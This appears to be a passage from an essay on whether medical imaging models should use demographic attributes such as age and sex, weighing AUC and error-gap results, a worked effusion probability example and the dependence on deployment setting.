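On Adult, a dataset of census records, removing the demographic information lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40. A milder approach, which makes the features match only among people with the same label, gave an AUC of 0.86 and a gap of 0.08.

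Others argue that these associations vary between places and partly reflect unequal care. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and that this effect can differ by region and period. Glocker and colleagues point to systematic misdiagnosis of some groups. Brown and colleagues warn that a model may give an attribute too much weight and neglect clinical evidence, which harms atypical patients such as men with breast cancer.

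Jones and Glocker prove that if the new patients resemble the training data, removing information that an ideal model would have used can only make predictions worse. Removal can help only if the association changes where the model is used, so the two sides need to settle whether it does.

Suppose 30% of older and 10% of younger patients at a hospital have an effusion, and an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is four times as likely with an effusion as without one. The probability of effusion is then 63% for an older patient and 31% for a younger one. A model that uses age and flags anything above 50% will flag only the older patient. This makes it more accurate overall, but it misses every younger patient whose effusion looks this faint. At a second hospital, where 20% of both age groups have effusions, the true probability given the same shadow is 50% for both patients, so the model overestimates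 the older patient's risk and underestimates the younger patient's.

The evidence on real X-rays partly supports each side. Kim and colleagues found that removing age lowered the AUC by 0.012 on average across their ten findings, and age-related effusions are visible on X-rays. But when Brown and colleagues balanced the ages in the training data for effusion, the models became fairer without lowering the AUC.

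The most useful missing fact is how common effusion is at each age in the hospital that will use the model, based on diagnoses confirmed by ultrasound or CT. If the age difference disappears in the confirmed diagnoses, the original labels produced it. If the difference is large in some hospitals and absent in others, it probably depends on who gets an X-ray, and a model trained at one hospital should not apply it at another. If it is similar everywhere, we would still need to know whether age improves predictions for patients whose X-rays look alike, and how much worse a missed effusion is than a false alarm.

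Whether using the correlation is a fault also depends on the model's task. If a model is meant to report visible fluid to a doctor who already knows the patient's age, using age would count the same evidence twice. If it ranks patients by risk before a doctor has seen them, age is fair evidence. For effusion, balancing the training data by age seems the better default, because it had no measurable downside. For breast cancer, ignoring sex would be a mistake because the difference between the sexes is very large.
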